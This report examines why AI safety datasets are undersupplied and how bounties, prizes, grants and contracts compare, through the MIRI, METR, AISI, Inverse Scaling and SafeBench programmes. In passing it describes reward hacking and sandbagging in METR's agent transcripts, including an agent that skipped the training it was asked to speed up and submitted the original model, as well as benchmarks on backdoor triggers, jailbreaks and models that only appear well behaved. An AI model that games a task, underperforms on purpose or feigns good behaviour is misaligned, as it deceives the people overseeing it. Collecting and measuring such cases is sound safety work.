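# Incentives for sharing AI safety datasets, and what bounties add

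## What is a shared AI safety dataset, and why might too few be made?

An AI safety dataset is a collection of prompts, tasks, transcripts or labels that researchers use to measure or reduce harmful or unintended behaviour in AI systems. Most recent ones concern large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the agents that developers build by giving these models tools such as a web browser or a command line. A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare systems. Once a good dataset exists, others can use it at almost no extra cost. Whether people build and share enough of them, and whether paying them would help, depends largely on who bears the cost of the work and who benefits from it.

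The simplest kind is a list of requests that a well-behaved model should refuse, such as StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024. Röttger's website, *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety*, describes it as 313 "forbidden questions" in six categories. Researchers ask a model the questions, often using a jailbreak (wording meant to get past its refusals), and score the answers.

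Testing an agent requires an evaluation task, which is a piece of work together with the files, environment and scoring needed to run it. *AgentHarm* (2024) consists of harmful jobs that take several steps and tools, with simple stand-ins for the real tools. It scores both an agent's willingness to start a job and its ability to finish, since an agent that agrees but does the work badly differs from one that refuses.

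Transcripts record what a system did, step by step. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, assembled 10,919 agent runs by 21 models on 403 tasks in a dataset called MALT. Its labels mark reward hacking (exploiting a task in a way its author did not intend) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In one run, an agent asked to speed up a model-training script skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model. Producing such data takes a lot of reading. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 runs by hand, and the whole set contains only 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking. For most of the sandbagging examples, METR had to instruct a model to misbehave.

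Preference labels record which of several answers people judged better, and developers use them to train models. BeaverTails, which Ji and colleagues published in 2023, is a dataset of these labels for making models safer.

Makers can release any of this at four levels. Public data is open to anyone. Anthropic, for instance, put all the transcripts from a set of experiments on misbehaving agents into an online viewer. Gated data goes only to people who identify themselves, accept conditions or obtain approval. A maker can also keep the data private and publish the results, or keep both private. Different parts of a dataset can have different levels of access. MALT, for example, has 7,179 public runs, and the full set is available on enquiry. The makers of AgentHarm withheld 30% of its tasks. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium,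 warned that later versions would probably not be fully open, partly because open test questions can leak into training data.

### Who makes the data, and how much is open

The most careful count of public data is *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review later published in the AAAI conference proceedings. It found 144 open text datasets from June 2018 to December 2024. Nine were published by the end of 2020, 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024.

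Universities and non-profits contributed to most of the datasets. They alone produced 69, companies alone produced 30, and 45 had authors from both academia and industry. Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI each contributed to 15 datasets, and Meta contributed to 13, the most of any company. Of the 156 organisations in the review, 101 contributed to only one dataset.

All 144 datasets are open because the reviewers admitted only data that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data. The review therefore counts open datasets but doesn't estimate what share of all safety datasets they make up. Some of the datasets missing from the public supply already exist inside companies. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 releases of leading models and found safety results for 16. For 11 of those 16, the developer had used undisclosed proprietary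 data, and three developers reported results only on such data.

Later counts are higher. Röttger's website listed 149 datasets in April 2025. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks, and Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identified 40 benchmarks for agents alone from the three years to March 2026. These counts can't be combined to track growth over time because each uses different inclusion criteria. They also show different trends. Röttger and colleagues found more datasets from 2024 than from 2023 and expected another record in 2025. Solanke's catalogue peaks at 57 benchmarks in 2023, then falls by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025.

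Solanke thinks the field suffers from fragmentation rather than scarcity, because different benchmarks use the same name, such as "safety score" or "accuracy", for quite different measurements. This is a good reason not to treat every new dataset as a gain. It doesn't settle whether people are building the datasets that would be worth most, a question the theory of public goods can help answer.

### Why the maker's return falls short

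Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who do not pay. A published safety dataset nearly meets both conditions, though leaks into training data complicate the first. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies this reasoning to training data that makes models safer, since every developer benefits from such data and so has a reason to let another developer pay for it. Open source software has the same problem. Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, modelled programmers who each decide whether to spend effort on an improvement that everyone will then have for free. *Communal resources in open source software development* describes the temptation for anyone who stands to benefit to wait for someone else to contribute.

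Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper, put the argument into a short model of benchmarks. Let I be the money invested in a benchmark, C(I) the full cost of that investment, q(I) the resulting quality, and V(q) the value of that quality to society. The best level of investment for society as a whole is where one more dollar's worth of effort just repays itself:

V′(q) · q′(I) = C′(I)

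A private maker captures only a fraction α of the value, with α below one, and so stops where

α · V′(q) · q′(I) = C′(I)

Because returns diminish and costs rise, the maker stops at a lower level of investment. This holds for any α below one, but the size of the shortfall depends on α, and the model does not include an estimate of its value. Esposito and Zhang add that the cost recurs. A test question distinguishes the best models from one another only if it is near the limit of their ability, so as models improve, the maker must commission harder questions from scarcer experts. Their evidence on these experts' pay comes from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour.

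Suppose a dataset would cost $10,000 to build and be worth $100,000 to all its users together, but would give its maker only $8,500 worth of satisfaction and career gains. A maker who considers only their own return won't build it, even though it is worth ten times its cost.

This argument predicts that people will still build datasets that bring them a private return, but will neglect work that mostly helps others. A new benchmark can bring a lot of credit. Solanke notes that AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, has over 2,600 citations though it was only ever a preprint. Maintaining an old benchmark brings less credit, and Solanke classed the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale.

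Other features of the open data also fit this picture. Röttger and colleagues found that 112 of their 144 datasets were intended only for evaluation, while six offered examples of good conversations for training. Of the 144, 113 were only in English. Yu and colleagues judged that 170 of their 210 benchmarks tested known risks with predefined triggers, while two tested for unforeseen risks. But these gaps could have other causes. Tests for known risks are easier to write, and English-speaking institutions publish most of the data. Reuse is firmer evidence that benefits spill over, since 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones.

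People who make a safety dataset may not learn whether it benefits anyone. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found that they often had no feedback on whether anyone used their work. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but still could not tell whether other developers had adopted it. Those working in industry based their own decisions on internal tests, user logs and user feedback, and did not use published benchmarks. Five people recruited through professional networks and social media cannot represent the field. Still, makers who cannot show that anyone uses their dataset will find it hard to build a reputation from it.

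### Five ways to pay

If the private return is too low, someone else can add to it. One way is a bounty, a payment promised in advance to anyone who delivers something that meets stated criteria. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that people unaffiliated with a developer had too little incentive to look for safety problems, and recommended that developers pilot bounties. Bounties differ from the four alternatives mainly in when the money arrives and who bears the loss if the work produces nothing.

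| Form | When the money arrives | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | After delivery, if the work meets the criteria | The contributor |
| Prize | After judging, and only for the best entries | The contributor, who can do sound work and still lose to a better entry |
| Grant | Usually before or during the work | Mostly the funder |
| Contract | On agreed terms, often partly on delivery | Both sides, as the terms divide it |
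| Salary | At regular intervals, whatever the result | The employer |

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made much the same distinction in a 2023 report on safety bounties. Bounty participants are paid only for the issues they find. By contrast, OpenAI paid invited experts to look for faults in GPT-4 before its release, and laboratories can contract outside auditors for similar work. The report counts judged contests as bounties, as organisers often do. But the difference between contests and other bounties matters to potential entrants, because in a contest the chance of payment depends on who else enters.

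### When a payment changes the outcome

That decision can be written as a condition. A person contributes if

m + r + pB ≥ c

Here m is the value the person puts on the work itself, r the gain in reputation or career, p the chance of being paid, B the payment and c the cost, which includes the person's time. All except p are in dollars. The product pB is the expected payment, the average amount the person would receive over many attempts.

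Without the payment, the same person contributes only if m + r ≥ c. A contribution is therefore additional, meaning that the payment brought it about, when m + r falls below c while m + r + pB reaches it. Put differently, m + r must lie in the band

c − pB ≤ m + r < c

The width of this band is pB. People above it would have contributed without the bounty, and people below it still don't contribute.

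For a hypothetical bounty with c = $10,000, B = $20,000 and p = 8%, the expected payment is $1,600, so the band runs from $8,400 to $10,000. Someone with m + r = $8,500, like the would-be maker of the unbuilt dataset above, now expects $10,100 and goes ahead. Someone with m + r = $8,000 expects $9,600 and declines. Someone with m + r = $12,000 also takes part, and might collect $20,000 for work they would have done anyway.

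The organiser pays for both kinds of participant, so the size of the bounty is a poor guide to the cost of getting something new. If 50 people enter with equal chances and ten of them lie in the band, the organiser should expect to pay four bounties of $20,000. That total of $80,000 works out to $8,000 for each additional entry. If only the entries that earn a bounty are useful, the expected number of useful additional entries is 0.8, and each costs $100,000.

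The same condition applies to data that already exists. A company that has built a private test set has already paid for it, whether or not it shares the set, so c is only the cost of sharing, which includes cleaning the files, removing personal details, and perhaps giving up an advantage over competitors. A payment far below the original cost might be enough to persuade the company to share, but if the advantage is large, perhaps no plausible payment would be.

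The condition treats an 8% chance of $20,000 as equal to a certain $1,600, but many people would prefer the certain sum, particularly if they cannot afford to work unpaid for weeks. The odds can be long for safety data. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports paying for nine of the 295 examples of agent misbehaviour submitted. The condition also assumes that m is fixed. If an offer of money makes people less willing to do the work for its own sake, which economists call crowding out, m falls as B rises, and a small bounty could lose more contributors than it gains.

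An organiser also cannot observe m or r. The person at $8,500 and the person at $12,000 send in the same kind of file, and both count as submissions. To tell them apart, the organiser needs some idea of what each would have done without the offer, for example from a comparable group that received no offer.

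## What happened when bounties paid for data made to order?

Between 2021 and 2025, three organisations offered bounties for safety data built to their own specifications. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wanted stories annotated with their authors' reasoning. METR and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) wanted evaluation tasks for AI agents. MIRI closed its project without the dataset it had hoped for. METR paid out more than $100,000 and then moved to contract work. AISI extended its deadline because so many people were interested, but that interest doesn't show that it received usable tasks.

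### Stories with the reasoning written in

MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project in November 2021 to find out whether a language model would be easier to understand if developers trained it to write out its thinking along with its output. The training required many examples of people doing the same, and MIRI chose text adventure games as the setting. In these games, a "dungeon master" describes a scene, the player types an action, and the dungeon master says what happens next. MIRI asked authors to write both parts and to add the dungeon master's thoughts at every step, such as what each character knows, where the tension in the plot lies and which facts to remember for later.

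In MIRI's example, a new student at a magical academy hears a shout. In the thoughts, a fire mage has just found a zombie, and the student's roommate recognises the mage's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The text that the player sees comes after these thoughts, and in it the roommate hopes that nobody is about to set the academy on fire.

A complete story, which MIRI called a run, would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them thoughts. MIRI guessed that a skilled author would need two months to write one run and that the experiment would need about 100 runs, or some 20 years of writing. It had tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. It then publicly offered $20,000 for each of the first ten acceptable runs and $1 million to whoever could supply the next 100. This was a large commitment for MIRI, which spent $5.3 million in all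 of 2022, according to Intellispect, a website that reproduces the tax filings of non-profits.

MIRI described the offer as a hybrid of a prize and a grant. Applicants with a promising plan could get an advance for salaries and writers, which MIRI would deduct from any later prize. They could also get desks in Berkeley and regular calls with senior researchers. To apply, they had to explain the format in their own words and write four short samples: two good, one borderline and one bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, or people he appointed would decide whether a finished run was good enough.

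MIRI also hoped the $1 million would attract a manager who could recruit and direct a pool of writers, and it expected to offer such a person a job. It thought a shortage of people able to run projects was the main limit on its work.

The length of the runs drew objections straight away. A researcher from EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, pointed out that models of the time could read only about 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, a small fraction of a 600-page story. The researcher added that many more people can write 60 pages than 600, and that a writer who gives up halfway wastes 30 pages instead of 300. Yudkowsky replied that length made each step easier to write, because an author with a good premise can keep going, whereas fitting a whole plot into 100 steps takes careful planning. But MIRI agreed to pay in proportion for shorter runs if they were complete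 and coherent. In January 2022 it accepted a first partial run of 266 steps, promised the team $5,320 for it, and put the text online as a guide for others.

In March 2023 MIRI announced that the $20,000 prizes were no longer available, without saying whether writers had claimed all ten. It now put new writers through a trial, paying them $100 for six to eight steps and an outline, then $50 for five more steps with detailed feedback. Those who passed got a contract at $10 a step, paid every month or every 100 steps.

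| Offer | Pay per step | Pay per word |
|---|---|---|
| First ten runs (2021 terms) | $20 | about 6.7 cents |
| Next 100 runs (2021 terms) | $10 | about 3.3 cents |
| New runs (2023 terms) | $10 | about 2.2 to 4 cents |

The first two rows use MIRI's estimate of 300 words a step. The third uses the 250 to 450 words given in WritersWeekly's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a listing for freelance writers. The 2023 rate matched what MIRI had always offered for runs in bulk, so writers lost only the premium on the first ten runs. The change also removed most of their risk and left the project closer to piecework than to a bounty, because they no longer had to produce months of work before finding out whether MIRI would pay.

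The pay may still have been too low. One reader of the original announcement argued that most publications paid six to ten cents a word, and that skilled writers would rather write ordinary short fiction, which could at least help their careers. MIRI's terms allowed it to reuse a run without naming the author, so a professional writer had little reputation to gain and money had to be nearly the whole incentive. Another reader, however, thought the work sounded fun and offered to write for a dollar a step.

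MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that it had hoped for a new type of dataset and for someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither hope had worked out. The field had also moved on, and data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful two years later. MIRI thanked the "many writers" who had contributed, so the project produced some text, but it did not say how many runs were finished or mention releasing them.

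The field did change after the announcement. About two months later, in January 2022, Google researchers reported that large models did better on some reasoning problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. By late 2024, several companies had released models that reason in writing before they answer. The dataset might therefore have lost much of its value even if writers had delivered it within a year. This explains MIRI's decision to stop, but not why two and a half years and a budget of $1.2 million had not been enough to complete the dataset.

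### Tasks priced by the hour

METR was looking for a different kind of contributor, mainly people who could write software. It wanted to measure what AI agents can do on their own, for which it needed a large and varied set of tasks. In METR's *Bounty*, which set out the terms in force around the start of 2024, the organisation divided the work into three parts and priced each one separately:

- An idea earned $20, in the form of a one-in-ten chance of $200, if METR developed it into a full specification.
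- A detailed specification earned $200 if METR was keen to use it.
- A working task earned three times what it would cost to hire a person to complete it, plus a bonus for qualities such as novelty.

For example, if an engineer paid $100 an hour would need ten hours for a task, its base price was $3,000, and a 50% bonus would raise that to $4,500. METR later simplified the rule to $300 for each hour a professional would need, with more for especially valuable tasks. For an engineer paid $100 an hour, both rules give the same base price.

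METR asked for tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, and in some cases more than 20. An agent had to be able to do the work through text, ideally by writing code, and the solution could not be easy to find online. Scores had to run from 0 to 1, preferably with credit for partial success. One example was to build a web version of an obscure variant of a board game. Players have already tested the rules for ambiguities, and a scorer can give marks for anything from a working board to the correct handling of rare moves. METR was less keen on simulated crimes that need a pretend victim to respond to whatever the agent tries.

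Contributors also had to get someone else to work through the task and look for unclear instructions, missing files and accidental shortcuts. They could share the bounty with this tester. METR expected such checks to be a substantial part of the work.

Two features of the programme reduced the risk for contributors. METR approved the specification and quoted a price before anyone built the full task, so a contributor with a poor idea would lose only the time spent describing it. METR also offered rewards besides money. Contributors whose work it used could get an acknowledgement in its paper and perhaps co-authorship, and good submissions could speed up a job application.

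At the base rate, $100,000 pays for about 333 hours of task time, enough for 55 six-hour tasks or 16 20-hour tasks. This conversion is rough because METR reported only that it had paid "over $100,000", and some of that may have gone on ideas, specifications and bonuses. METR gave the total in its guide for contributors but did not say how many tasks it had bought.

Task time is also different from the time a contributor spends. Suppose someone needs 40 hours to build, document and test a ten-hour task. The $3,000 bounty works out at $75 an hour if METR accepts the task, and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who already has suitable material can earn far more per hour. METR encouraged people to reuse such material, suggesting university coursework or the trial projects that employers set for job applicants. This kind of bounty can bring out existing private material as well as pay for new work.

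Some people wanted to contribute but didn't meet METR's requirements. One puzzle-game designer had an unreleased game that looked suitable, but METR needed its tasks kept off the public internet. The designer had made the game for people and thought it would be too sad to use it only for testing models. The designer offered to write new puzzles instead, and METR replied that it might want between ten and 50, paying around $1,000 each for the later ones. Another volunteer knew the programming language Python but not Docker, the software METR used to package its tasks. METR replied that it probably didn't have time to teach the setup.

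METR closed the bounty to new submissions in November 2024. It gave no reason in *Pausing the Bounty*, but it invited people with ideas for tasks to get in touch and said it was hiring contractors to build them, so it still wanted tasks. METR may have received too few good submissions, or spent too much time on weak ones. Or the bounty may have already helped METR find recruits, so that it could hire the best contributors directly.

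### A government bounty in two stages

AISI was taking applications for its own bounty in the same month and thanked METR for advice on the programme. The institute, which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI asked for tasks that would show whether a system can act autonomously in risky ways, such as copying itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and helps it recover from errors.

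Applicants first submitted only a design, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those who went on to build an evaluation received £2,000 for computing costs and agreed a timetable with AISI, which promised feedback during the work. They received the full bounty only if the finished evaluation met the criteria. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 for each hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. This implies about 30 to 75 hours of work per task, if the lower rate goes with the lower total and the higher rate with the higher total.

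METR based its price on how long a task would take a person to solve, so contributors who found a quick way to build a long task earned more per hour. AISI based its price on how long the task took to build. This protects contributors whose tasks turn out to be laborious, but AISI then has to judge how many hours were reasonable.

Entering the first stage took little work. Arcadia Impact organised a one-day event in London to support the bounty, where participants had four and a half hours to produce a design. According to Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations*, 49 people signed up, and the event was open to people without a technical background. It had its own judges and a prize pool of £3,400, so a team could win money on the day whatever AISI later decided. Under MIRI's original terms, an author might have had to write for two months before reaching a comparable decision.

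AISI moved the deadline for designs from 30 November to 14 December 2024 because interest was higher than it had expected. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025. The extension is evidence that the offer reached people who wanted to take part, but it is little evidence of the value of what they built, because AISI announced it before finished work was due.

### Hiring people instead

Several readers of MIRI's 2021 announcement asked why it didn't simply use a company that supplies human-written data. The following summer, two recent graduates looked into founding such a company for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They interviewed about 15 researchers, most of whom used data from people.

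The interviews confirmed that collecting this data was expensive. A member of the team behind WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, estimated that data collection took about 60% of the team's effort. Another researcher's team would have paid about three times its current rate for much better data. But nobody said they urgently needed a new supplier. Researchers who had used the vendor Surge AI were mostly satisfied with it, and the larger companies had their own data teams or were building them. The graduates decided not to go ahead.

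They also found that much of the difficulty would remain no matter who supplied the data. Researchers seldom knew exactly what they wanted at the start. They wrote instructions, revised them after seeing the results and tried again, and they regarded this as part of the research. One said that explaining an idea reliably was often more work than carrying it out. This is a problem for a bounty, because people may already be working to the published terms when the organiser learns that the terms are wrong, whereas a contractor paid by the hour can start on the new version the next day.

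The graduates had considered the Visible Thoughts Project as their first job but turned it down. They were close to what MIRI was looking for, since they wanted to build an organisation that could produce data at scale. But they found MIRI's plans for the data vague, and they didn't want a new organisation to depend on whether one man liked the result. They also objected to the length of the runs, which they thought would each take at least three months to write. They were less sure of this objection, because MIRI had told them that authors who wrote good steps usually didn't mind writing many.

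Fifteen interviews in a small research community aren't enough to establish how well vendors serve it, and the market may have changed in the four years since. But the graduates' reasons for declining show how a bounty of more than $1 million can fail to attract a suitable candidate when there is a large chance of spending a year on the project and getting nothing.

With a contract, organisations compete before they do the work. In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI is part of, awarded Rethink Priorities UK a £5 million contract for research and evaluations on AI risks. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70% of the decision, price for 20% and social value for 10%. The 17 losing bidders lost the time they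 put into their bids, but none had to build a full set of evaluations first.

The same £5 million would buy more than 300 tasks at the top of the bounty's indicated range, although the contract also covers research on the effects of AI risks and ways to reduce them. The contract overlaps with the bounty's subject, autonomous capabilities, but DSIT did not present it as a replacement. When AISI launched the bounty, it was also running a programme of grants of up to £200,000. AISI seems to have used bounties, grants and contracts for different purposes.

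METR chose contractors in the end, although a bounty can look cheaper. It estimated a suitable engineer's pay at $100 to $200 an hour, so the $300 it offered per hour of task time would buy between one and a half and three hours of that engineer's work. In the example above, where a ten-hour task takes 40 hours to build, a contractor on $100 an hour would cost $4,000, while the bounty costs $3,000. METR would also have to pay the contractor even if the task turned out to be useless. But the $300 rate leaves out the staff time needed to review submissions, and a contractor who has built one good task will probably need less help with the next.

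### Do bounties suit work that is easy to specify and check?

One explanation for these results is that bounties work when a buyer can describe the product fully in advance and check it quickly on delivery. The contrast between MIRI and METR fits this explanation fairly well. MIRI needed a long sample, answers to common questions and trial passages from each applicant to convey what it wanted, and the decision still depended on personal judgement. METR could give contributors a template, a scoring scale and a price per hour, and it bought a substantial amount of work.

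METR's tasks were not easy to check, though. A scoring program can mark an agent's answer in seconds, but somebody first has to make sure that the program doesn't, for example, reject a correct answer over formatting or give full marks to an agent that has found a shortcut. METR called quality assurance the main difficulty in assessing submissions. If a bounty needs work that is easy to check, METR's should have struggled. Perhaps it did, and closed for that reason, but the explanation is hard to test if it can account for both the $100,000 and the closure.

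The size of each piece of work may matter as much. A contributor could send METR a specification or AISI a design after a few hours or days, while MIRI at first wanted a manuscript as long as several novels. From 2023 MIRI paid for small pieces at short intervals and gave feedback early, but the project still fell short, which suggests that size is not the whole explanation. This is only a partial test, because MIRI stopped recruiting seven months after it announced the new rate, by which time the data was already losing its value.

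The programmes also drew on different groups of people. Many software engineers would like a job in AI safety, and a task for METR could help them get one. A fiction writer had less to gain from an uncredited story. The three programmes differed in subject, pay, timing and audience, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one factor.

All three programmes did more than publish their criteria and wait for deliveries. MIRI urged people to talk to its staff before putting in much time, METR approved specifications first, and AISI made approval a formal stage. The organisers evidently doubted that a written specification would be enough, even for software.

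It is also unclear how much of the work depended on the money. The data was almost certainly new, because few people would write a 1,000-step annotated adventure, or build an agent task to METR's template and keep it secret, unless someone had asked them to. But contributors had other reasons to take part, including credit and the prospect of a job at METR. Some of MIRI's readers were ready to help for very little money, and EleutherAI's researcher offered to train the models for free. None of the three organisers reported a comparison group that would separate the effect of the payment from that of the request. For METR, even a count of how many bounty contributors later became contractors would help show whether the bounty closed because it had failed to find good people or because it had found them.

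## What did open prize contests produce?

MIRI, METR and AISI each asked for a particular kind of data. Organisers of a prize contest can instead announce a goal, let entrants decide what to build, and pay for the best submissions. The contests held since 2022 all attracted plenty of entries. They differ much more in how much money reached entrants, how much of the work would have existed anyway, and who can now use the data.

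### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Language models usually improve at most tasks as developers make them larger and train them on more text. In June 2022 a team based at New York University offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. The launch post, *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)*, argued that such tasks could reveal a flaw in how the models are trained. A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text. If it gets better at prediction but worse at something people care about, more of the same training may make the problem worse.

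The organisers divided the pool into one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. An entry had to contain at least 300 examples, each with a prompt and a correct answer. Entrants also had to explain why the task mattered and show how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. They could run these tests in a web browser. In *Inverse Scaling Prize ($100k grand prize) submissions are open!*, Kim (2022) told linguists that they didn't need much machine learning experience. The contest had two rounds, with deadlines in August and October. First-round entrants received results and reviewers' comments in time to revise and resubmit their work.

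Entrants could choose examples that happened to trip up one family of models, so the organisers also tested each dataset on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Datasets could also contain wrong answers. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Inverse Scaling* that swapping the answers to a list of true-or-false questions would almost certainly make larger models look worse. The organisers therefore had contractors answer a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task. The contractors agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time on every task.

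The contest received 99 submissions, 50 in the first round and 49 in the second. An earlier announcement of the first-round winners, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, reported 43 submissions for that round. The total counts some work twice because people could resubmit, and the organisers put the number of different entries at over 80. They awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and released the winning datasets under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit.

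Those datasets contain 37,524 examples. More than half come from a single task about rounding numbers, and the smallest dataset has exactly 300. The entrants made the smallest one by using a simple rule to insert "not" after "is" in existing multiple-choice questions, so that a model had to identify, for example, what a beagle is not. The number of examples is a poor guide to how much work a dataset took.

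Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize. McKenzie and colleagues thought the winning tasks helped to explain how language models work, but many didn't show convincingly that failure would have serious consequences outside a test. If no entry meets a high standard, organisers can keep the prize money even though the entrants have done the work.

The 11 prizes of $5,000 add up to $55,000, or 22% of the pool, though winners may have received slightly less. In August 2022 Kim credited the prize pool to the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy about two weeks after the contest closed, which probably explains why another funder, Open Philanthropy, supplied the money in the end. Its grant was for $49,500, which is $5,500 less than the prizes' total. The organisers had said they would pay the winners who were eligible for prize money,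 so perhaps one was not, or perhaps another source covered the difference. Either way, entrants received only about a fifth of the advertised sum. They had also risked the sponsor failing before the judges finished, which few of them probably considered.

Later models reversed many of the trends that had won prizes. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested PaLM, a family of Google models, on the 11 tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance kept falling on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

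A task called Hindsight Neglect shows how this can happen. The prompt describes people who took bets and asks whether each made the right decision. In ten worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question concerns someone who won a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5. The right answer is no, since the bet loses $46.70 on average. Small models guess. Medium-sized models pick up the pattern that winners made the right decision, answer yes, and do worse than chance. The largest PaLM model did much better, perhaps because it could weigh the odds and ignore the pattern. Wei and colleagues suggested that each of the contest's tasks contains an easier, misleading task of this sort, though they called the idea speculative. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then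 rose to 100% with GPT-4.

Models sometimes still did a task badly after the trend reversed. On the questions with an added "not", the best PaLM result was still close to chance. On a task that asked models to repeat a sentence without correcting its mistakes, the larger PaLM models still scored lower than the small ones. GPT-4 did poorly when asked for a famous saying with a changed ending. But on all four tasks where PaLM had kept getting worse, adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline.

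The organisers wanted tasks on which larger models do worse, but they could check this only up to the largest models they could use in 2022. By the end of 2023, most of the winning tasks no longer showed this pattern for PaLM. The datasets were still useful, since Google and OpenAI both ran new models on them, and the reversals gave researchers a reason to distrust trends measured only on smaller models. Much of the data was probably new, because few people would have assembled 300 examples of such an unusual pattern without being asked. As with the earlier bounties, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the request.

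### Prizes for new benchmarks

The organisers of SafeBench promised a fixed number of prizes, so entrants did not face the same risk that most of the pool would go unspent. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, opened the contest on 25 March 2024 with support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for benchmarks that measured AI safety. Entrants had until 25 February 2025 to submit.

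The Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a newsletter that also announced the winners, reported nearly 100 submissions. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come of progress on it, and how easily others could evaluate the measurements. They gave first prizes to these three:

- Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises.
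- AgentDojo, which has 97 realistic tasks and more than 600 tests of how agents cope with untrustworthy data.
- BackdoorLLM, which measures how vulnerable models are to hidden triggers.

The five second prizes went to benchmarks. One has 324 pairs of models in which one model only appears to be well behaved, so that researchers can try to detect the deception from its internal workings. Another has over 13,000 questions that test models on facts about themselves and their situation. The other three cover attacks on web applications, jailbreaks of models that accept images, and errors in biological laboratory protocols. The papers, code and data for all eight winners are public.

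The contest drew about 100 entries and paid an average of about $2,500 per entry. About 8% of entries won, and the average prize was $31,250. At $100 an hour, the lower of METR's estimates for an engineer's pay, $2,500 covers 25 hours, far less time than a team needs to build and test a good benchmark. The Inverse Scaling Prize would have paid a similar average, $2,525 per entry, if it had awarded its whole pool. It gave only third prizes, so its average was at most $556.

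These averages understate the incentive for a strong team. A group that thought it had a 50% chance of winning a first prize would have expected $25,000 on average from entering, which might well have justified a few extra months of work. Whether SafeBench prompted such work depends on what the winners would have done without it.

The rules allowed teams to enter a paper they had already published, provided it came out after the launch date, so they could enter benchmarks they had started before the launch. Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and four colleagues from ETH Zurich and the agent security company Invariant Labs published AgentDojo in June 2024, less than three months after the launch. A team of 27, based mainly at Stanford University, published Cybench in August 2024, less than five months after the launch. If the prize had prompted either project, the team would have had to plan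 and build the benchmark, test several models and write the paper in that time. This is possible, but it seems more likely that both projects were already under way. The timing is clearer for JailBreakV, the benchmark on models that accept images, which appeared in early April 2024, within two weeks of the launch. Its authors had almost certainly done most of the work before they could have heard of the prize.

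These authors had other reasons to do the work. AgentDojo and Cybench both appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, which matter a great deal for academic careers. The prize money was also small once split among a large team. An average return of $2,500 would have been about $93 for each of Cybench's 27 authors, and even the $50,000 they won was only about $1,850 each.

The dates don't rule out smaller effects. The Center for AI Safety required entrants to make their code and data public unless it agreed to an exception for a dangerous capability, and this may have persuaded some teams to release more than they had planned. It also accepted entries without a paper if they included a thorough description and source code. CVE-Bench, the benchmark on web applications, came out in March 2025, so the idea for it could have come after the launch. But SafeBench almost certainly did not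 prompt at least one of the benchmarks it rewarded, and it probably did not prompt two others.

Supporters of the contest could reply that it would mainly affect later work. Researchers choosing a new project can see that careful benchmarks win money and attention, and winners can mention the award when applying for jobs or grants. This raises r, the gain in reputation defined in the first section, even for people who never entered. The effect would be especially welcome if researchers usually get more credit for new models or attacks than for tests.

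This is plausible, but it depends on researchers expecting more prizes, or on employers and funders caring about the first one. Cybench also had recognition before it won, since the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had used it. The Center for AI Safety said it hoped to see future work inspired by the winners. It could check whether the prize led to such work by comparing what the winners built next with what entrants who narrowly missed a prize built next.

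### Misbehaviour that makes a good story

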